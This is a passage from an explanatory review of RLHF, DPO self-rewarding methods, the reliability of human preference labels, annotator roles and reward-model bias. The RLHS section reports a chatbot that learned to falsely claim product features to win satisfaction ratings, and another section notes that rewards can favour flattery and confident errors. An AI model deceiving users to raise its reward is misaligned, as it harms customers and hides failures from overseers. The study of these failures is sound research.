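The researchers evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's responses with reference responses and can adjust the win rate for length. After two rounds, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 20.7%, and the Llama model's from 18.2% to 27.6%. These gains may be inflated, because the researchers chose β by performance on AlpacaEval 2 itself. But both models also improved on Arena-Hard, which uses a different model to judge responses to 500 technical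 queries. The Llama model's score there rose from 22.3% to 39.1%.

The separate parts of the method contributed very unequally. These are Zephyr's results after one round:

| Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward only | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Implicit reward, half original pairs | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Implicit reward with length penalty | 18.9% | 19.3% |
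| Length penalty and half original pairs | 19.0% | 17.7% |

On its own, the implicit reward added less than one point to the length-controlled win rate, while the length penalty added more than five. Through the penalty, the researchers supplied a judgment that the labels did not contain, that length should not decide which response wins. The benchmark's adjustment for length favours this judgment. The implicit reward alone did better on the raw win rate, gaining nearly five points, but its responses were also longer.

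The researchers also gave Zephyr and the Llama model further DPO training on the original pairs. Zephyr's win rate fell to 5.0% by the second round, while the Llama model gained about three points. Repeating the old data was therefore at best a weak substitute for pairs made from the policy's own responses, and Chen and colleagues suspect that training on such responses is one of the main sources of improvement.

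They also tried prompting each model to grade its own responses from 0 to 5 instead of using the implicit reward. After one round, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate was 15.4% with prompted grades and 19.0% with DICE, but the raw win rates were almost identical, at 17.8% and 17.7%. It is therefore hard to tell how much of DICE's advantage comes from the implicit reward and how much from the length penalty.

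Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds, and they warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse. The ideal calculation gives one reason to expect a plateau even when the reward is sound. In the three-response example, the second round raises the average reward by 0.53 and the fourth by only 0.10, because by then the policy already gives its favoured response nearly all the time. Quality can also plateau because the remaining gains in reward come from the reward's errors, and win rates from an automated judge may not distinguish the two causes.

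### Self-rewarding with a written rubric

Experiments on "self-rewarding" models often do not use the implicit reward. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which introduced the term, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted the model to grade each response out of five against a written rubric covering relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

The researchers started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. A separate model, fixed in advance, wrote new prompts. The model in training then wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each response three times. The responses it graded best and worst became a pair for DPO. The researchers ran two rounds of this self-training, counting the model after the initial training as the first iteration.

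The model's grading improved along with its responses. Its agreement with human rankings on held-out pairs rose from 78.7% in the first iteration to 80.4% in the second and 81.7% in the third. Over the same iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later models to a baseline by a wider margin than they preferred the earlier ones.

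The agreement figures are better evidence about human preferences than the DICE results because people produced the rankings, but they concern a different reward. With a rubric, developers describe in words what a good response should do, and the model can apply what it learned about those words in its initial training. The implicit reward has no such instructions. Agreement also depended heavily on the rubric's wording. With the baseline model, it was 65.1% for this rubric and 26.6% for a differently worded five-point scale.

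Other results were less encouraging. The average length of the model's responses rose from 1,092 to 2,552 between the first and third iterations, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the higher win rate. Mathematics and logical reasoning barely improved. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge. The share of top-graded responses that people also ranked highest fell from 44.3% in the second iteration to 43.2% in the third.

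Yuan and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary and expect the improvement to level off in realistic settings. They ran no safety evaluation, and they leave open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading. They measured agreement on pairs of responses that people had already ranked, so their figures don't show whether the grading stayed accurate on the longer responses that the later models wrote.

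### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that iterative self-rewarding can succeed from a weak starting model. Their reward is the log-probability that the current policy assigns to a response, log π, whereas the implicit reward compares that log-probability with a reference policy's. Each round trains the policy on this reward, with a KL penalty measured against the policy from the start of that round.

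With β = 1 in the notation used here, the ideal update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Starting from the reference policy in the three-response example, one update raises the probability of the first response from 60% to 78%, and a second raises it to 94%. This response has the lowest reward of the three, and its probability rises only because it was the most likely at the start. Starting from π₁ instead, repeated updates converge on the second response, although the third has twice its reward.

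These are successes by the theorem's standard. Fu and colleagues count a failure when the final model gives too little probability to its own most likely response, and they show that the share of prompts where this happens shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per round. This definition of failure does not involve people's preferences. Fu and colleagues note that the early rounds are not aimed at fitting an external true preference, but they still describe the result as robust alignment, which the theorem does not establish in the ordinary sense of the word.

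The theorem's other main claim is that the starting model's influence fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The bound has a constant term, 1/√c, and a decaying term that starts at √κ₀. The value c is the lowest probability that any version of the model, including the starting one, gives to its most likely response on any prompt. For the starting model, κ₀ is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of its most likely response. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so κ₀ is at most 1/c. The decaying term is therefore never larger than the constant one, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. This follows from the paper's definitions, although the paper does not draw the conclusion.

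A model's confidence can still be useful where its most likely answer is usually right. Fu and colleagues cite 2025 work in which log-probability rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. In maths, many lines of reasoning often lead to the same right answer while wrong answers vary, so favouring the most likely answer can remove occasional mistakes. It is less clear why the most likely response should be the best one when deciding how long, blunt or cautious a reply should be.

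Fu and colleagues report that self-rewarding experiments typically show large gains in the early rounds and then a plateau, which they interpret as support for their theory. They also describe a 2025 method that adds regularisation to keep DPO's implicit rewards consistent from one round to the next. Consistency makes the labels more stable, but an implicit reward that favours long responses in every round would also be consistent.

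### Adding fresh human labels

New human labels can correct a mistake that self-generated labels preserve. In the earlier example, seven of the ten coin flips favoured A. Suppose a developer adds 90 more labels and refits DPO from the original reference policy with β = 1 (these figures are also original calculations). The true reward gap is zero because nobody prefers either response.

| Source of the 90 extra labels | Expected labels for A, out of 100 | Fitted gap in reward |
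|---|---|---|
| None (the original ten) | 7 of 10 | 0.85 |
| People with no preference | 52 | 0.08 |
| Policy, drawn with its own probabilities | 70 | 0.85 |
| Policy, always choosing the higher score | 97 | 3.48 |

The gap nearly disappears with fresh human labels, but labels drawn from the policy's own probabilities leave it unchanged and make it appear to be based on 100 observations instead of ten. A developer who computed a margin of error from the full dataset would become confident in a preference that doesn't exist. Always labelling the higher-scoring response as the winner quadruples the error.

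The original pairs that Chen and colleagues mixed into DICE are less useful than fresh labels would be. They keep the policy from drifting away from the preferences in the original labels, but they also repeat any errors in those labels. Mixing them in added 2.6 points to Zephyr's length-controlled win rate without the length penalty, but almost nothing with it. The DICE experiments did not include a model trained on the same number of new human labels, so they do not show how far self-generated labels can replace human ones.

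In early experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, human labels collected during training helped on summarisation but hardly at all on simpler style tasks. Although these experiments used an explicit reward model, they suggest that self-generated labels are least risky where the first round of human labels already covers most of what the policy will produce.

The implicit reward can also help developers decide which human labels to use, without replacing any. Qi and colleagues compute the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses in each labelled pair. They train only on the pairs with the smallest gaps, because pairs with wide gaps contribute little to DPO training. With 10% of the data, their method beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, across four datasets and two kinds of training. Chen and colleagues cite related work that uses implicit rewards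 to choose which pairs annotators should label.

This use is safer because an error in the implicit reward affects which labels a model trains on, not the labels themselves. It can still favour mislabelled pairs. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so they first select those where the implicit reward contradicts the label. At β = 1, a pair with a gap of −2 has a weight of 0.88 in the policy update, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no gap and 0.12 for one with a gap of 2. Some of these contradictions will be errors by the policy, which has the most to learn from them, and others will be mistakes by the annotator. Telling them apart requires another human judgment of the same pair.

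## What a preference label shows and what authority it has

A second human judgment of the same pair can expose an annotator's mistake, but only if the annotator has a settled preference. Alignment researchers tend to assume that people have such preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers, found that most do not define human values and use preferences as a stand-in. Before treating human labels as "true preferences", a developer needs to know whether the labels reflect preferences at all, and why those preferences should decide how a model behaves.

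### Why an answer may not be a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check what a label measures before they decide how to combine it with others. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. RLHF treats each label as a record of a preference that the annotator already held.
2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion.
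3. People who do care about the subject often build a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
4. People read the same criterion differently, so two annotators who judge "helpfulness" may be judging different things.
5. These problems are most common with unfamiliar or value-laden questions, which matter most for alignment.
6. So some labels do not measure what RLHF assumes, and better methods of combining them won't fix that.

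The second premise goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no stable attitude to report. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. People give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results a great deal.

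The evidence cited for the third premise comes from experiments on judgment. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose A over B and then give B the higher score, so developers can't assume that scores and comparisons are interchangeable.

One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" will give the same answers every time, so repeating the question to that annotator won't reveal that others interpret the word differently.

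Ghafouri and colleagues think many RLHF tasks involve clear differences in quality, on which annotators probably have stable preferences. In the bread example, most people who know that the fridge makes bread stale will reliably prefer the answer that says so, but they may have no settled view on how friendly the answer should be.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

The researchers looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses out of 100. In PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is, also out of 100. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56%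 of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These rates probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses, so the annotator may have had a good reason to change the score in the others. The 56% figure is also hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. It is much closer to the 55% that the paper's appendix gives for a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs. If those pairs match only on the prompt, many of them compare different answers. The PluriHarms rate includes pairs in which the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher rating.

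The stricter comparisons are more convincing. In 44 of the PRISM cases, an annotator had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers sorted these cases into four types:

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested handling |
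|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built on the spot from whatever stands out | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A failure of the task, such as confusion or inattention | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
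| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may still be unsettled | 2% | Use it for training |

A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and then 54. The researchers class this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1, which they class as an artefact. They assigned these types by judging the content themselves and looked only at inconsistent cases, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many PRISM labels reflect genuine preferences.

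PluriHarms tested how sensitive harm ratings were to a prompt's wording. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of the 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. For four other pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to be rated as more harmful, but in 8% of comparisons the other prompt was rated more than 15 points higher. The test used only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which were equivalent.

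### Whether the contradictions change the result

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when developers combine unreliable labels, using a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. On average, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the other half did.

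These 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, though the paper's abstract describes them as the shift in average ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The researchers also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's judgment of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated this by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. The appendix gives counts instead of a percentage. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the judgment for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. Drawing from a random half would presumably also change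 some judgments on borderline prompts, so inconsistency may not explain the whole effect.

The measure can also count annotators as inconsistent because they draw careful distinctions. An annotator who rates a mild privacy request at 10 and a serious one at 90 has highly variable ratings within that theme. The study therefore supports the claim that single labels can be unreliable better than the claim that unreliable annotators are too permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency would improve a trained reward model.

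### Can unstable choices still be useful?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an unstable choice can still carry a weak signal when an annotator weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. If such an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model represents this as a score gap of log 3, or about 1.10, which can be recovered with enough labels. But they argue that the model cannot distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference, or from one whose choices depend on wording or the order of presentation.

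How much this matters depends on whether the errors point in one direction. Suppose half the annotators pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick at random. The pooled rate for A is 70%, so the score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, the best policy would give A 84% of the time instead of 99%. Training still moves the policy in the right direction, but less far. (These numbers are original calculations.)

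Suppose the other half always pick B because it is longer. The pooled rate for A then falls to 45%, so the reward favours B. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

A developer could fit a richer model, with a separate reliability for each annotator and prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because each type of response calls for a different remedy. Careless mistakes clearly explain some contradictions, but the researchers say that contradictions persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

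Repeating some items is a cheap way to identify annotators who answer almost at random. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost $250. Finding out what people mean by "helpful", however, requires interviews or comparisons between groups.

Unstable labels also make the accuracy figures for implicit rewards harder to interpret. If one label in five is effectively a coin flip, a scorer that ranks all the remaining pairs correctly will agree with only 90% of the labels. A reward model or AI judge that scores higher than that on the same kind of data has probably learned something about how annotators respond to wording or layout.

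### Judging a response before its consequences

A preference can also be stable and sincere but rest on a false belief that the response created. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a shopping chatbot that could see product features that the customer could not. For example, if a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the chatbot falsely says that one has it, the customer may rate the conversation highly and only later discover the mistake.

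The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play the customer and compare pairs of conversations. In one condition, it judged them immediately. In the other, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first learned the outcome of the purchase, such as whether the product met the requirement. The researchers measured utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product was unsuitable. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose over training while utility fell, and the chatbot learned to claim features the products lacked.

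They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no warning. The chatbot had learned to produce the reward error X, defined earlier, by making customers too optimistic. However, an AI system supplied the training labels, so the experiment does not show how often human annotators would reward the same behaviour.

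Hindsight also works best when a later event can settle the question. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but there may be no comparable test of a condolence letter. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complex chains of consequences would need other forms of simulation. A person judging afterwards has better information but may still be forming a preference on the spot.

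### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think that preferences are the wrong target, even if they are measured better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a preference records only that one option is better than another, not why. An annotator who picks response A in the bread example may have chosen it for its accuracy or its brevity. Those reasons lead to opposite choices when the accurate answer is the longer one, so a developer who knows only the original choice cannot tell which answer the annotator would prefer in that case.

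They also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good. With a single reward, one option must score higher or the two must tie.

Preferences also change, so it is unclear whether a system should serve a person's earlier or later ones. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, current training methods treat preferences as static. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system could satisfy people's preferences by changing what they want.

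Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. They concede that learning a reward is reasonable for narrow tasks where people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking maths homework. Many requests to a language model are like this, so the criticism applies mainly to using one reward for everything a general assistant does.

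A defender of preference data can also reply that developers would still have to find out which standards people accept, and that surveys about standards face the same problems as preference labels. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, people may endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". This reply seems right, but a role can still make the annotator's question easier, because "Does this answer give the correct dose?" has a clearer meaning than "Which answer do you prefer?"

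*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences altogether, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate ones often lead societies into dysfunction. Someone would then have to decide which preferences count as flaws, and would need the authority to do so.

### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a developer should act on an annotator's judgment and finds three possible answers.

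Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked largely this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If an annotator in this role departs from what the designers want, the designers can overrule the label.

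When annotators provide evidence, they help designers find something out. They may know whether a medical claim is true, or their answers may show what the public finds offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF work in this category because its researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

Under the authority model, the annotators' decision counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" that represents the public. Designers would have a reason to follow the annotators' decisions even when they disagreed, much as a citizen has a reason to follow a law he would have voted against.

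The choice of role affects every stage of annotation:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgments | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels; measure agreement | Usually one verdict, with disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict |
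| Evidence about public views | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both checks, since disagreement may be real | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be allowed to say this? | Avoid both checks, since annotators set the standard | A fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

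A developer cannot give annotators authority and also remove those who disagree with the designers, because the annotators' authority depends on their independence. If the developer then claims that the public made the decision, responsibility for any harm appears to shift away from the people who kept control, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". It is easier to treat labels as both evidence and a source of authority. A jury's verdict, for example, may deserve respect both because it tends to be accurate and because the jurors were chosen at random.

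Vague instructions cause a related problem. OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could reasonably follow company policy, give a personal opinion or guess what the public would think. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators often disagree. It also gives a practical reason for the different readings of "helpful" that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

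Whether a missing preference matters also depends on the annotator's role, although neither paper makes this point. Under extension, an annotator with no opinion can still give a good label if she knows what the designers want. In a study of public views, the absence of an opinion is a finding, and a forced choice hides it. Under authority, a vote may count even if the voter has no settled view, as it does in a legislature, but annotators should then have the time and information to form one.

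Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role according to the question. Annotators with medical knowledge can give evidence about a dose, and a representative sample can give evidence about what is offensive. Extension suits questions of tone, because the company can decide how cheerful its product sounds. Whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy calls for authority, because the public has a stake in how the question is settled. Developers would then need separate annotation processes and a way to weigh them when they conflict.

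### Objections to giving annotators authority

For Coyne, a decision has authority if it gives others a somewhat binding reason to act, whether or not it is correct, so the term can apply even to the decisions of people paid to compare chatbot responses. No single annotator has this authority, but a group could have it if its members were a random or representative sample and the designers had agreed to be bound by its decisions. Coyne draws on philosophers who defend choosing legislators by lot, so anyone who rejects that idea will find annotators' authority harder to accept.

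A second objection is that annotators usually judge whether something is harmful or helpful, which sounds like giving evidence. Coyne answers that many of these questions are too open to have a correct answer, so the annotators are making a decision. This is plausible for a question about political neutrality, but less so when an annotator thinks he is checking facts, because people who exercise authority should at least know that they are doing so.

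Designers also write the instructions and pay the annotators. Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies that can supervise those same governments, and that designers could likewise commit to staying out of annotators' decisions. The comparison works only if the designers give up control. Members of an independent agency often have legal protection against dismissal, whereas a developer can usually end an annotation contract.

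### When the policy labels its own data

Coyne's roles can also help assess a policy that labels new data with its implicit reward. The following argument is original to this report.

Designers who are satisfied that the original labels express their judgments may use such a policy for extension, applying those judgments to new pairs as a trained annotator would. They can check its labels against their own and overrule it. The policy should also have to meet the same standard as a human annotator. In the chat experiment described earlier, the implicit reward agreed with 64.6% of held-out labels. The tasks differ, but this is below OpenAI's 75% cutoff for human applicants.

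The policy's labels contain no information about people beyond what is already in the two models, so they add no independent evidence. A policy whose scores favour the right response on 60% of pairs will be right on 60% of pairs however many labels it produces. By contrast, if 101 annotators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time.

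The policy also cannot represent people who did not take part in the original annotation. If farmers or teenagers were missing from that round, even a million generated labels would not add their preferences. As for the annotators who did take part, choosing between particular responses did not authorise a model to decide later cases for them.

The best reply is that, before any annotator saw it, the model learned from text by a vast number of people, most of whom never labelled anything. Coyne accepts that when a model applies written principles to a response, its judgment may carry evidence from that text about what words mean and what communities think. Designers cannot read this information directly from the model's weights, so they could learn something new from a label. Liang and colleagues likewise argue that hindsight can improve feedback even when the AI's own world model simulates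 the outcomes, because the response being judged does not influence the simulation.

This is a good defence of asking a model to apply a principle or predict a consequence, but a weaker defence of the implicit reward, because much of what both models learned from the original text cancels out. That text still influences how the preference training generalises to new prompts, but the change in probabilities comes from the preference training, and so from the original labels.

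The same reply can defend the policy's authority. Representatives regularly decide matters that nobody foresaw when they took office, and often delegate the details. In Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public writes the principles, and Coyne describes the model as extending that group's judgments. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who apply existing rules and precedents to new cases. Where precedents support several answers, a judge must appeal to something else, such as justice or policy, and gives reasons that later courts can examine.

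A policy could therefore apply a representative body's decisions, just as it could apply its designers' decisions. The policy's authority would then come from that body. Its members would need to know that the policy was acting for them, and be able to inspect and overturn its labels. An implicit reward gives them only a number to inspect, so they would have to decide any case where the original labels support several answers.

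## Whose preferences a reward model encodes

Annotators supply the labels that train a reward model, but the developer recruits the annotators, writes their instructions, picks the prompts and discards labels that look unusable. The reward model also starts as a copy of a language model, whose initial training has already made some words and ideas more likely than others. As a result, the reward can reflect preferences that the annotators never expressed.

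### Annotators and their instructions

Changing the annotators can change the reward considerably. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models at OpenAI. One learned from people similar to ChatGPT's general users, the other from experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

To describe what each model rewarded, the researchers trained a language model to write rubrics. An AI judge applied each rubric to pairs of responses, and training favoured the rubrics that led the judge to the same verdicts as the reward model. High-scoring rubrics for the two groups differed in several ways:

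| Feature of a response | Reward model from general users | Reward model from policy experts |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete output, such as code or a list | Valued highly, even with minor inaccuracies | Valued if it is accurate and matches the exact request |
| The user's premise | Accept it and sound confident | Avoid invented details; ask one targeted question if needed |
| Unrequested suggestions | Often welcome | Penalised when they crowd out the answer |
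| Caution | Penalised when the user invites a guess | Short refusals, under 60 words |

Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the first reward could encourage flattery and confident errors. However, the two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the table does not isolate their preferences. The experts also knew OpenAI's policies, which makes it hard to separate their own views from the company's rules. The rubrics are incomplete too. Those for the general users reproduced about 76% of the reward model's choices on new pairs.

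OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers. The company's public Model Spec describes its current views on how its models should behave.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several parts of the company approve the final version. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and many more have commented, including staff in legal and communications. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate. An annotator who follows rules written partly for that purpose expresses a company's interests as well as a preference between two answers.

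The Model Spec is only a partial record of annotators' instructions. OpenAI describes it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and says it leaves out some internal policy distinctions and details of training. An outsider can learn from it what the company wants in general, but not how an annotator should have judged a particular pair of responses.

### Public consultation and the choice of questions

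People outside a company can also influence its rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. Each ranked four responses per prompt, for 5 to 20 prompts. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

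Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how far people accept the written rules, because GPT-5 had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. GPT-5 may sometimes have ranked a response highly because people tend to like such responses, whatever the Spec said.

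OpenAI staff turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A researcher reviewed the responses, and a reasoning model searched for changes that would improve agreement. Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy and planned product changes. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

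*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gave public input a more direct role than OpenAI's survey, in which the public's views were advice to the people who write the rules. It describes collecting people's preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turning them into written principles, and fine-tuning a language model to follow those principles.

Whoever chooses a survey's questions also limits what people can object to. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI survey that used artificial prompts based on parts of the Model Spec that seemed open to debate, such as fairness, empathy and political manipulation. A language model wrote the candidate responses. Participants could say which response they liked best and write their own criteria, but they had little opportunity to raise subjects OpenAI had not chosen.

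After people had answered, language models removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers published these as a full set, along with a condensed set of at most four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen mainly for high average ratings.

For a prompt about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, the full set includes a criterion for taking a clear, one-sided stance, which participants rated negatively on average. The condensed set includes a criterion for giving the pros and cons, but none about taking a side. For a prompt on the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes a positively rated criterion for giving relevant Islamic context. The condensed set omits it but keeps a criterion for mentioning gender equality.

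Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed set of criteria often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. It still predicted people's choices between new responses about as well as the full set did. With either set, people chose the response that met more of the criteria slightly more than 60% of the time. But this figure is an average over all participants, so it would barely change if the condensed criteria served a small group badly.

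### Comparing reward models with survey groups

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examines whose opinions finished reward models resemble, rather than who supplied their labels. It covers seven open models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant.

Most of the demographic comparisons used OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of the American public. It records answers from 60 groups, defined by features such as age, income, religion and political party. Elle also used PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations that includes information about the participants.

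The method has three steps. First, the reward model scores each possible answer to a question. Next, a formula converts the scores into proportions that sum to one:

share of answer a = e^(r(a)) / Σ_b e^(r(b)),

where b runs over all the possible answers. Finally, Elle compares these proportions with the answers of a group:

alignment = average over questions of [1 − D(model, group) / D_max].

D is a distance between the two sets of proportions, and D_max is its largest possible value. An alignment of 1 means the proportions match exactly on every question. For OpinionQA, where answers have a natural order, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the shares would have to move to match. For PRISM, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence.

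On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of OpenAssistant's two Pythia models. These figures look high, but a reward model can reach such a level without any opinions. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% between four ordered answers. The table gives the alignment of two imaginary reward models with this group (these are original calculations):

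| Reward model | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Scores every answer equally | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Puts almost everything on the group's favourite answer | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The second reward model correctly scores the most common answer highest, yet it gets the lower alignment. The measure therefore depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores as well as on which answers score highest. This could explain part of the difference between Beaver and Pythia.

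Elle puts more weight on the ranking of groups, which was fairly consistent across the seven models on OpinionQA. The average Spearman correlation was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Consistency was highest for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), much lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

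This is better evidence of a shared bias than the overall alignment figures, but it has a similar weakness. A reward model that scored every answer equally would have an alignment of 1.00 with a group that was evenly divided among four ordered answers. Its alignment would be 0.63 with a group that split 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. If several reward models score survey answers almost equally, they will all have higher alignment with divided groups than with united ones.

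Some of the results fit this explanation. People with more extreme political views ranked poorly, and people who gave their party as "Other" ranked well. Testing a scorer that gives every answer the same reward would show how much of the ranking comes from the spread of each group's opinions. The seven models are not fully independent, since three came from the same developer.

Elle also tested the models on stereotypes. In one question from the BBQ dataset, witnesses see a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing, and the reward model scores possible answers about who planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Beaver never gave such an answer its highest score, while the two Pythia models often did, sometimes even when the question contained enough information to answer it. All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than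 on questions about some other groups.

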